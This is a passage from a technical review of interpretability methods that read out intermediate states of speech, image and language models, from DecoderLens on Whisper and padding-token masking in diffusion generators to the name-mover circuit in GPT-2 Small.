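A speech decoder often produces stock phrases when its input contains little usable information. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the complete Whisper-large-v3 on 301,317 audio files that contained no speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of this text and "thanks for watching" another tenth, presumably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. The type of sound made little difference, and the same file often gave a different phrase when cut to a different length. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) masks the decoder's self-attention heads one at a time to find the source of such text. If a phrase like these appears when an early encoder layer is read through the decoder, it is probably the decoder's default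 output and not information from that layer.

The best evidence on this comes from Glazer and colleagues' comparison of Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio. By their description, Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper-large-v3's encoder unchanged but passes its output to a general language model. On 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, the two models' readings of the encoder hardly resembled each other.

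Whisper's decoder mostly produced no output when reading encoder layers up to 22. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that started like the recording and then departed from it. One speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to describe an agitated day, but the readout at layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, the output began to repeat in loops, which affected around 60% of the samples and were worst at layer 30. Only the last two of the 32 layers gave clean transcripts.

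Qwen2-Audio's decoder gave accurate transcripts for the last five layers, including those at which Whisper's decoder was looping. For earlier layers it produced stock phrases. "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once in 390 of the 400 files, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues think the sentence may come from RAVDESS, a dataset of acted emotional speech. The layer at which a transcript appears therefore depends on the decoder as well as the encoder. With only Whisper's decoder, one might have concluded that layer 30 has no usable transcript. Qwen2-Audio's stock phrases might also have been mistaken for content in the recordings if there had been no second decoder to compare them with.

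The loops probably have more to do with the decoder too. In a separate experiment, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that tend to make the complete Whisper model repeat itself. Replacing the cross-attention output of decoder layer 23 alone with its value from a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76% of them. Interventions on self-attention and feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. If the loops in the encoder readouts have the same cause, they occur because cross-attention fails to track its position in an unfamiliar encoder state.

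*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a related objection to methods in which one language model describes the activations of another. On some of the usual tests, the describing model can do equally well from the input text alone. DecoderLens avoids this problem because its decoder receives the input only through the encoder state. But the decoder can produce some outputs by default, whatever the encoder state, and these can be mistaken for information in that state. A similar remedy is to run the decoder on noise, or on the encoder state of an unrelated input, and disregard any output that still appears.

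Another remedy is to look up the vocabulary token nearest to each vector instead of generating text with the decoder. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) did this for speech models in which a small adapter converts the encoder's output into input vectors for a language model. In the models with a Whisper encoder, the tokens nearest to these converted vectors tended to give the meaning of the speech in English, whatever the spoken language. In Phi-4-Multimodal, which has a different encoder, the tokens spelled out the sound of the speech using English words. Because a lookup generates no text, it cannot complete a sentence that the speaker left unfinished. But it works only where the vectors are meant to stand in for tokens, so it cannot replace DecoderLens inside the encoder.

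### When an earlier layer works better

In the Flan-T5 result, a middle layer beat the top one, but the best of 24 layers on a given set of questions will look good partly by luck. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, avoided this problem by choosing the layer on one set of recordings and testing it on another. They applied DecoderLens to Whisper-large-v2 in seven languages that they count as unsupported by the model, and considered only layers 24 to 32.

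An earlier layer had a lower character error rate than the last one in five of the seven languages. For Javanese, layer 29 reduced the rate from 41.3% to 36.1%. The last layer filled the transcript with Indonesian words, while layer 29 stayed closer to what the speaker said. For Cebuano and Kabuverdianu, the rate fell by less than two points. The largest drop was for Kyrgyz, from 138.2% to 100.5%, but neither transcript would be usable. An error rate above 100% is possible only if the model inserts a lot of extra text.

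These results fit the idea that the last layers pull the encoder state towards languages the model knows well. They also show that DecoderLens can have practical value even when its readings are hard to interpret, since a better transcript is useful whether the improvement comes from the encoder or the decoder.

Skipping encoder layers does not always ruin the transcription. *Six Layers Less* (2026) removes the six least important encoder layers from Whisper-large-v3-turbo, a faster variant of large-v3, and the average word error rate rises only from 18.2% to 21.9% before any retraining. Reading large-v3 at layer 26 also skips six layers, but they are the top six, and the result was the sentence about the bathroom. The decoder must depend on something the top layers do. DecoderLens does not show whether they finish recognizing the words or mainly convert them into a form the decoder can use.

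### Decoders that add content

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in weather forecasting in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They examined GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, three models with a long series of processing blocks between an encoder and a decoder. When they decoded the intermediate states directly, the maps showed traces of the model's internal grid and some physically impossible values, particularly in the early blocks. They therefore then used trained corrections for drift.

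With the corrections in place, they skipped the processing blocks and connected the encoder directly to the decoder. The output was already a rough forecast rather than a copy of today's weather. In GraphCast, this forecast's error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather will not change. Its predicted changes in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, had a correlation of 0.82 with the full model's. The correlation was 0.61 for the other two models.

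The experiment does not separate the encoder's contribution to this from the decoder's. But a researcher who read the first intermediate state in the ordinary way would have credited that state with a forecast that the decoder helped produce, just as Flan-T5's decoder may have helped produce the capitals.

### Looking inside a layer

Even a reliable reading identifies only a layer, not which attention heads or neurons in it made the difference, or how. Langedijk and colleagues recommend combining DecoderLens with methods that can identify these. Glazer and colleagues did this with activation patching. They built 700 synthetic recordings in which a speaker says an unlikely word where a similar-sounding one would fit better, such as "white lice" in a sentence about rice. Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. Replacing the activations of encoder components with activations from white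 noise restored the word actually spoken in 130 of those 153. The bias towards the likelier word was therefore already present in the encoder, which is usually assumed to handle sound while the decoder handles context.

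## Prompt tokens and image-encoder parts read out as pictures

DecoderLens reads a whole encoder layer at once. In image generators, researchers can read out one prompt token at a time, because the text encoder passes on a separate vector for each token. They can keep one of these vectors, blank out all the others and use the generator in place of the output head to produce a picture.

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until an image remains. The prompt guides these steps through attention. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, cross-attention passes information from the text vectors to the image patches, and the text vectors stay the same throughout. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image vectors go through attention together, so the text vectors change as the image takes shape. The text encoder is usually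 a language model built for another purpose. In T5, each token's vector depends on the whole prompt. In Gemma, and in the text half of CLIP (a pair of encoders that match images with captions), it depends only on that token and the ones before it.

### Whole layers: Diffusion Lens

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, did for image generators what DecoderLens does for translation and speech. If $h^l$ is the set of token vectors after encoder layer $l$ and $ln_f$ the encoder's final normalization, the picture for that layer is

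$$I = \text{Diff}\big(ln_f(h^l)\big),$$

where Diff is the complete diffusion process. They applied it to every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP, and Deep Floyd, which uses T5. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered some 66,000 questions about what the images showed.

In Deep Floyd, whose encoder has 24 layers after the embedding, prompts for a single object began to work between layers 4 and 16. Prompts for an object with a colour needed layers 16 to 20, and prompts for two coloured objects needed layers 20 to 24. Early layers often produced the right objects in the wrong arrangement. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Well-known animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while obscure ones such as the dik-dik,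 a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. At lower layers, the images for obscure animals showed some animal, then some mammal.

Toker and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually instead of at one particular layer, but representational drift could also explain the pictures, as with DecoderLens. Layer 12's output might already represent the dik-dik specifically, but in a form that the generator can draw only as a generic mammal. The generator could still draw a recognizable kangaroo despite the same drift because it was trained on many more pictures of kangaroos.

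Drift does not explain the opposite pattern well, where an early layer succeeds and the last one fails. This happened in about 80% of the failures on simple prompts with one coloured object or a spatial relation, although having several earlier layers also gives more chances for one to succeed. The pictures from intermediate layers help distinguish two kinds of failure that look alike in the final image. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the final image did not combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, probably because "black bear" is such a common phrase.

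### One token, with padding for the rest

Image generators usually expect prompts of a fixed length, so the software fills the unused positions with a padding token. These positions are a convenient source of neutral values. *Padding Tone* (2025), a later study by Toker and others, developed the procedure, and Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, applied it to single words and pieces of words:

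1. Encode the full prompt, which gives the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$.
2. Encode a sequence of the same length that contains only padding tokens, which gives $p_1, \dots, p_N$.
3. Choose the positions to read, and build a mixed sequence that has the prompt's vector $h_i$ at each of them and the padding vector $p_i$ everywhere else.
4. Run the generator on the mixed sequence.
5. Ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, whether the images show the thing in question.

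Because the masking happens after encoding, a kept vector still carries information from the other words, so the result differs from prompting the generator with that word alone. *Padding Tone* prefers encoded padding as the filler because it has the same length and distribution as ordinary encoder output but contains no information about the prompt.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the generators FLUX-schnell, FLUX-dev, SDXL-Turbo and Sana. They took 1,053 prompts from two standard test sets and split them into lexical items, which are words or fixed expressions with a single meaning, such as "hot air balloon". Keeping only nouns, names and adjectives left 3,891 items. The judge was the open model Qwen2-VL-72B. Their main figures are for FLUX-schnell, whose principal text encoder is T5.

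T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". The vector for "lic" alone produced images of pelicans, while the other two did not. "Gate" was enough for "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", and "T" for "T-shirt". Kaplan and colleagues call a token that produces the item by itself a representative token, and 89% of items had at least one. Most items had one or two, and in items of several tokens, 52% of the tokens were not representative. It's unclear why T5 favours one token over another. Whether a token is representative is only moderately related to how much of the item's spelling it covers, and hardly related to how often the token and the item occur together in training text.

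Kaplan and colleagues then masked all the non-representative tokens. On the 339 prompts in this test, the failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%, a relative reduction of 21%. Only about 14 failures became successes, and 2 successes became failures. Still, if masking had just produced another random draw of images, about as many prompts should have changed in each direction, and a split of 14 to 2 would be unlikely. So these tokens do seem to interfere sometimes. A simple linear classifier can identify non-representative tokens from their vectors with 90% precision, without generating an image for every token.

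Of the 11% of items without a representative token, 88% were also missing from the image made with all their tokens. Kaplan and colleagues then had T5's decoder describe each missing item's encoding in words, and the description was right 67% of the time. For "tuba", which FLUX failed to draw, the decoder described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. The encoder had represented the concept, but the generator could not turn it into a picture. An empty image, like an empty Whisper transcript, is therefore little evidence about what an encoder represents.

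### "Pool" beside "table"

The same masking can show whether one item's vectors contain information about another item. Given the prompt "a pool by a table", FLUX draws a billiard table. Kaplan and colleagues kept only the vector for "pool" and still got a billiard table. When they changed the prompt to "a pool by a chair", the vector for "pool" produced a swimming pool. The mistake was therefore already present in the vectors that the encoder passed to the generator.

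To count such cases, they made two sets of images for each item, one from its vectors in the full prompt and one from the item encoded by itself. They recorded information flow between two items if the judge saw the other item in the full-prompt images but not in the images of the item alone. Of 15,950 pairs, 1,699 (10.65%) showed it. Some of this flow is expected, because the words belong together grammatically, like "old" and "man" in "a portrait of an old man". Excluding such pairs, the figure was 6.5%.

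These percentages are unreliable because the judge, Qwen2-VL, makes mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues had three people label 100 cases, half from each experiment. Qwen2-VL was right on 92.7% of the cases about single items but only 81% of those about flow between items. That error rate is too high to measure a rate of about a tenth precisely. If Qwen2-VL wrongly detected a second object in just 5% of the pairs without flow, those errors would account for over 40% of the positives.

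The evidence that flow can cause errors is stronger, because limiting the flow corrected most of them. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which context pulls a word towards the wrong meaning, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", which produces images of baseball bats. In 93% of them, the word's vectors from the full prompt showed the wrong meaning, while the same word encoded with only its own modifiers showed the right one. Replacing only the first set of vectors with the second reduced misreadings from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. The starting rates are high because the researchers selected prompts that fail. The closed model Nano-Banana misread the same prompts 26% of the time, counting an image as a misreading if a neutral context, such as a football stadium, corrected it.

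### Padding is not always neutral

*Padding Tone* tested whether padding carries information about the prompt. Padding positions go through the same encoder layers as the words and can pick up information from them. The study generated images from the words' vectors with clean padding, and from the prompt's own padding with the words masked, using 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. The table compares these images with those from the full encoding using KID, a measure of distance between two sets of images. A lower KID means the sets are more alike.

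| Model | Words kept, padding clean | Padding kept, words masked |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| LDM | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The encoder's padding is practically empty in the first three models, but in LLaMA-UNet it gave a better likeness than the words did. The models differ because the developers of the first three kept the text encoder fixed while the generator learned, whereas in LDM and LLaMA-UNet the encoder learned along with the generator and could put useful information anywhere. The procedure above still works for these two models because it also replaces the prompt's own padding. Masking only the other words would leave much of the prompt's information in place.

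FLUX's padding is empty when generation starts but may not stay empty, because its text vectors change during generation. *Padding Tone* tested this by masking the words again before every attention block at every step, so that only the padding could carry information forward. The resulting images scored 0.22 for similarity to the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for clean padding throughout. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy style but not the scene.

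Later studies found similar behaviour in other positions that were supposed to be blank. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that with an empty prompt, individual padding tokens attend to distinct regions of the image. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that some text tokens in large generators have unusually long vectors, which suggests that the model may use them as scratch space. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed case. Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a chat template, and five of the template's tokens reach the generator. On short prompts, these five tokens received 76% of the image's attention to the text. Replacing their vectors with the average over 100 prompts hardly changed the images (median similarity 0.99), so by the usual test they carry almost nothing.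 However, further interventions showed that they help to keep the object's identity stable. They pick up this identity from the image itself, in the second block.

This is less of a problem for "pelican". If every other position starts out clean, any pelican in the image must come from "lic" and from what the generator learned in training, even if the information passes through the padding. But the method can't establish where the information sits once generation has started.

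### CLIP and Gemma behave differently from T5

In an encoder that reads from left to right, "pe" cannot contain information about the letters that follow. Sana uses such an encoder, Gemma, and its representative token is typically the last one of the item, as expected. Flow between items is also more common in Sana, at 17.45% of pairs, and only runs forwards. For example, in "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" affects "hat", but not the reverse.

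The method works much worse on SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP. 55% of items had no representative token, and most single-token images were abstract or unrelated to the item. CLIP's training compares images with the vector of one special token at the end of the text, so most of the meaning collects in that token. Kaplan and colleagues found that images made from it alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, against 73% for the full prompt. Reading any other token requires masking this one, which removes most of what the generator relies on, so the word tokens in SDXL-Turbo may contain more information than their images show.

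### How much context do generators use?

If items mostly stay separate, a generator should work without the context that the encoder adds to each word. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this with another kind of neutral value in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They replaced each token's vector with an average over unrelated sentences containing the same word at the same position. This average preserves the word and its position but removes everything specific to the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 produced images about as good as with the full encoding, even for prompts such as "a white box on a black box", where the meaning depends on word order.

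Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, found the opposite in small generators trained from scratch on pictures of two shapes. With T5 as the encoder, masking the words for the spatial relation had little effect. Masking the second shape word lowered accuracy by 50% on the shapes, on matching colours to shapes and on the spatial relation. The generator took the relation, such as "above" or "to the left of", from the vector for the second shape word, such as "circle". Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the part of that vector that represented one relation and adding the part for another, which moved the shapes to match the new relation. Just inserting "the" before the second shape word reduced accuracy on the relation from 81% to 50%.

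The two results are compatible if T5 writes context into its vectors and generators differ in whether they learn to use it. A small model trained only on pairs of shapes is likely to learn the shortcut. The result also reveals a limitation of the test for information flow, which detects only whether a second object appears in the picture. A vector for "circle" that also held "above" would presumably still produce a circle, and the judge would report no flow. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that 89% of pairs show no flow therefore applies only to visible objects, and the vectors may share a good deal of other information.

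### Attention heads in an image encoder

Researchers have also read out parts of image encoders. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that divides an image into patches and collects its result at one extra position, the class token. A matrix $P$ then projects the class token's final vector into a space shared by images and texts. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picking the closest. Researchers can compare any vector in this space with sentences in the same way, including one from a single attention head.

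Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split the image vector much as direct logit attribution splits a logit. With $z^0$ for the class token's initial vector, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ for what layer $l$'s attention and feed-forward blocks add to it,

$$M(\text{image}) = P z^0 + \sum_l P a^l + \sum_l P m^l .$$

Each $a^l$ splits further into one term per head and image patch. The final normalization uses the mean and divisor from the actual run.

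To find out which terms matter, they replaced some of them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. The average keeps what a component adds to every image and removes what is specific to a particular image. Replacing all the feed-forward terms in the ViT-L model reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention terms also made little difference, except in the last four layers. The feed-forward result covers only direct effects, because later layers still receive the true feed-forward outputs.

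Gandelsman and colleagues then labelled the 64 heads in those four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts from 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it finds the description along which the head's output varies most from image to image, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads' top descriptions were about colours, numbers of objects or places. With each head reduced to its 60 best descriptions and everything else set to averages, accuracy was still 72.77%.

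The labels also helped improve CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP tends to classify these birds by their background. Setting the heads labelled as location heads to their averages raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so not all of the gain is due to the labels. In the larger ViT-H, averaging the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

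Many heads have no such clear role. The top descriptions for one were "Energetic children", "Grumpy facial expression", "Intricate ceramic patterns" and a photo taken in Bangkok. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may make sense only in combination, or that the pool lacked the right description. TextSpan always returns its best match from the pool, so a list of labels doesn't by itself show that a head has a describable role. The method also requires the components' contributions to be in a space shared with text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends it to other image encoders by mapping their components' contributions into CLIP's space with a linear map.

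### Drawing what a single head contributes

A picture can show things that nobody has written a description for. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 can draw from the vectors of a CLIP image encoder, here one with 48 layers of 16 heads. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) first applied Diffusion Lens to this encoder's residual stream, and the pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30. The method mostly failed on single heads and feed-forward blocks, many of which gave similar pictures that had little to do with the input.

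Their alternative, the Diffusion Steering Lens, compares two runs of the encoder, one on the real image and one on random noise. Let $x$ be a head's output on the image and $x^*$ its output on the noise. In the noise run, they replace $x^*$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100,$$

and hold the output of every later head and feed-forward block at its value from the noise run. Holding these outputs fixed blocks the indirect effects, so the picture reflects only the head's own contribution. If $r^*$ is the final stream of the noise run, the generator receives the normalized and projected version of

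$$r^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*).$$

This suggests why the plain lens failed. Suppose a head's output is (10, 1) on the image and (10, 0) on noise, so that only the second number depends on the image. Dividing (10, 1) by its length gives about (0.995, 0.1), which is nearly what any other image would give. The steering lens subtracts the constant part, leaving (0, 1), then multiplies this by $\alpha$ and adds it to $r^*$. If $r^*$ is (30, 40) and $\alpha$ is 100, the stream becomes (30, 140), or about (0.21, 0.98) after normalization, and the second number dominates. With $\alpha$ at 1, the stream would be (30, 41), hardly distinguishable from the noise run. Takatsuki and colleagues found that low values of $\alpha$ gave noisy images and that values above 10 gave stable ones. However, the picture no longer shows how much a head matters, since a hundredfold increase can make even a weak contribution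 fill the image.

Takatsuki and colleagues therefore checked the pictures by removing heads. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the encoder's output more, though some of these heads made little difference. This relationship was weaker with the plain lens. In a second test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures showed a flower. Removing those heads moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. This worked better than removing equally many random heads from the same layers, and almost as well as removing heads chosen directly by the effect of their removal. They used only eight photographs. They also caution that such strong steering may alter what a representation contains and that the generator can add artefacts of its own.

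## Attention heads in a name-completion task

In a language model, the unembedding matrix relates a head's output directly to words, so researchers need neither an image generator nor a list of descriptions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this matrix to study how GPT-2 Small fills in a missing name. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

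The prompts combine 15 templates with 100 first names, each a single token. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, gives a single example. At the end of a similar prompt, in which John gives someone a bottle of milk, the logit is 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". This difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John" (70% against 4.5%).

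As Chughtai and colleagues point out, the model must first work out that a name comes next, and then which name. The logit difference measures only the second step. This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the task is only about 80%. A prompt would count as a failure there if the model's first choice is "the", even if "Mary" scores higher than "John".

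### Projecting each head onto the difference

Let $h$ be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at the last token, "to". Its direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$A(h) = \frac{(\gamma \odot h)\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{s},$$

which is direct logit attribution, with the same $u$, $\gamma$ and $s$ as before, applied to two tokens at once.

The tutorial computes it for eight prompts in four pairs. The two prompts in a pair have opposite answers, which cancels any general preference for one name. GPT-2 Small has such preferences. For example, the final normalization's offset alone makes the logit for "John" one higher than the logit for "Mary".

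The logit lens shows no sign that the model can do the task until layer 7 (layers and heads count from zero, so GPT-2 Small's layers are 0 to 11). Layer 9's attention block produces almost all of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and the attention blocks of layers 10 and 11 then reduce it. The feed-forward blocks contribute very little directly. Only a few of the model's 144 heads matter much. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9) strongly increase the difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 strongly decrease it. Head 10.7 alone lowers it by about 1.9 logits, which makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one.

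Wang and colleagues had found these heads by path patching rather than by projection. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. The change could still pass through feed-forward blocks, so path patching measures slightly more than the formula does. Wang and colleagues called the three heads that supported the right name (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) name-mover heads, and the two that opposed it (10.7 and 11.10) negative name-mover heads. The projection identifies the same strongest heads with far less computation.

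*VISIT* (2023) projected heads onto the whole vocabulary instead of two chosen names. It found "Mary" among the top tokens for the name movers and with very low probability for the negative name movers. This is a useful check because a head could score well on the difference between the two names just by lowering "John".

### Testing whether the heads copy

A large projection shows that a head favours "Mary" in a given prompt, but not that it copies names in general. Wang and colleagues therefore measured where the name movers attend, and found that on average 0.59 of their attention goes to the indirect object. Over 500 prompts, a head's attention to a name and its projection onto that name's unembedding column had a correlation above 0.81. These projections left out the final normalization, but approximate corrections for it gave similar results.

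They then tested the heads' weights directly:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position after the first layer's feed-forward block.
2. Multiply it by the head's value and output matrices, which gives what the head would add if all its attention were on that name.
3. Apply the output head and check whether the name is among the top five tokens.

All three name movers passed for more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the sign of the matrices was reversed, the negative name movers passed for 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The negative name movers attend to the same name as the name movers but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that this is hedging, which would limit the model's training loss when its answer is wrong.

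*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified these five heads the same way using only their weights. It also found that each head implements many other relations, so "name mover" describes only their role in this task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers also raised the score of the correct next token, and the negative ones lowered it.

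In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified one of the model's heads as measuring the width of a line of text, but on ordinary text the head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. They conclude that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

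### The heads that the readout misses

The readout cannot explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John", because the heads responsible hardly affect the logits directly. Some write at earlier token positions, so their output is not in the final stream at "to". Others write at "to", but their output mainly affects where later heads attend.

Path patching can find such heads because the changed path can end at another head instead of at the logits. For a sending head and a receiving head, it works like this:

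1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sending head's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs.
3. Record what the receiving head's input would now be.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that input, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues first applied this to the name movers' queries, the vectors at "to" that determine where these heads attend. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. On average, they give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

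These heads could be passing on which name to avoid or where it stands. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, its position or both were different. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is swapped, and $t$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the swapped one. With both swapped, the measured difference was −3.16, almost the reverse of the normal 3.55. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position". The vocabulary has no token for that, so a readout in words would probably miss it even if the vector were large.

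Repeating the procedure starting from the S-inhibition heads led back to the start of the model. The table lists the main heads in the order they act.

| Class | Heads | Where they write | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | record which token came before |
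| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | use that record to locate the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | raise "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lower "Mary" |

The full circuit has 26 heads. The other 11 are eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed, and three less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Only the last two rows of the table stand out in the direct readout. TransformerLens confirms the route by patching the whole residual stream at one position and layer at a time. The deciding information is at the second "John" in the early layers and moves to "to" in layers 7 and 8.

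The circuit consists only of attention heads, and leaving out the feed-forward blocks is a more serious omission. The blocks' direct contributions are tiny, but when Wang and colleagues masked every one after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name got the higher logit. The team did not investigate what these blocks do.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating both names should cause errors. In one such prompt, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence notes that Mary had a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. On such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing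 the circuit. But the direct readout alone, which shows heads copying "Mary", would have given no reason to look for them.

Gradients can narrow the search for heads worth intervening on. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tests this on the same task with EuroLLM 1.7B, whose logit difference is 5.26. It forces each head in turn to put 99% of its attention on a chosen token. The 3% of head and token combinations that the gradients ranked highest included every one that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60. Testing only that 3% would reduce computation by almost 97%. Combinations that already had high attention mostly brought no gain, so strong attention is a poor guide to where an intervention will help.

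### Splitting a head by source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its attribution splits in the same way. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention to position $j$, $v_j$ the value vector there and $W_O$ the head's output matrix, that position's contribution to the logit of token $y$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y \cdot (W_O v_j),$$

leaving out the final normalization. The contributions add up to the head's total. With a similar breakdown, *VISIT* traced the negative effect of the layer 10 head on "Mary" to the word "Mary" in the prompt.

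Chughtai and colleagues used the split to classify heads in their factual prompts, such as the one about the Colosseum. They call a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"), and a relation head if the ratio is reversed. The rest are mixed heads, whose totals combine separate contributions from the subject and the relation. The split also helps explain some errors. For example, a subject head still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, because its output hardly depends on the question.

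The information at a source position may have come from elsewhere in the prompt. In mixed heads, the relation's tokens often favour the right answer too, because earlier layers have copied information about the subject to them. Chughtai and colleagues warn that this makes the split less reliable in longer prompts.

Luger and colleagues give an example from a text about a trip to Zambia. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", a connection that would have looked like noise from the tokens alone. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head tends to connect places that do not belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

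### Heads that retrieve meaning

The name movers raise the logit of the same word they attend to. Many methods for finding heads that retrieve information from long texts rely on this behavior, counting how often the token with the most attention is also the next token in the output. These methods miss heads that attend to one word or phrase and raise the logit of another, such as a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises "Yuki", a name that the passage connects with the tower.

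Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they contribute to the answer instead. Their method, LOCOS, starts from $\phi_j$ with the correct answer as $y$. If the relevant passage has $n$ tokens and the whole text has $N$, a head's score at that step is

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{passage}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{passage}} \phi_j .$$

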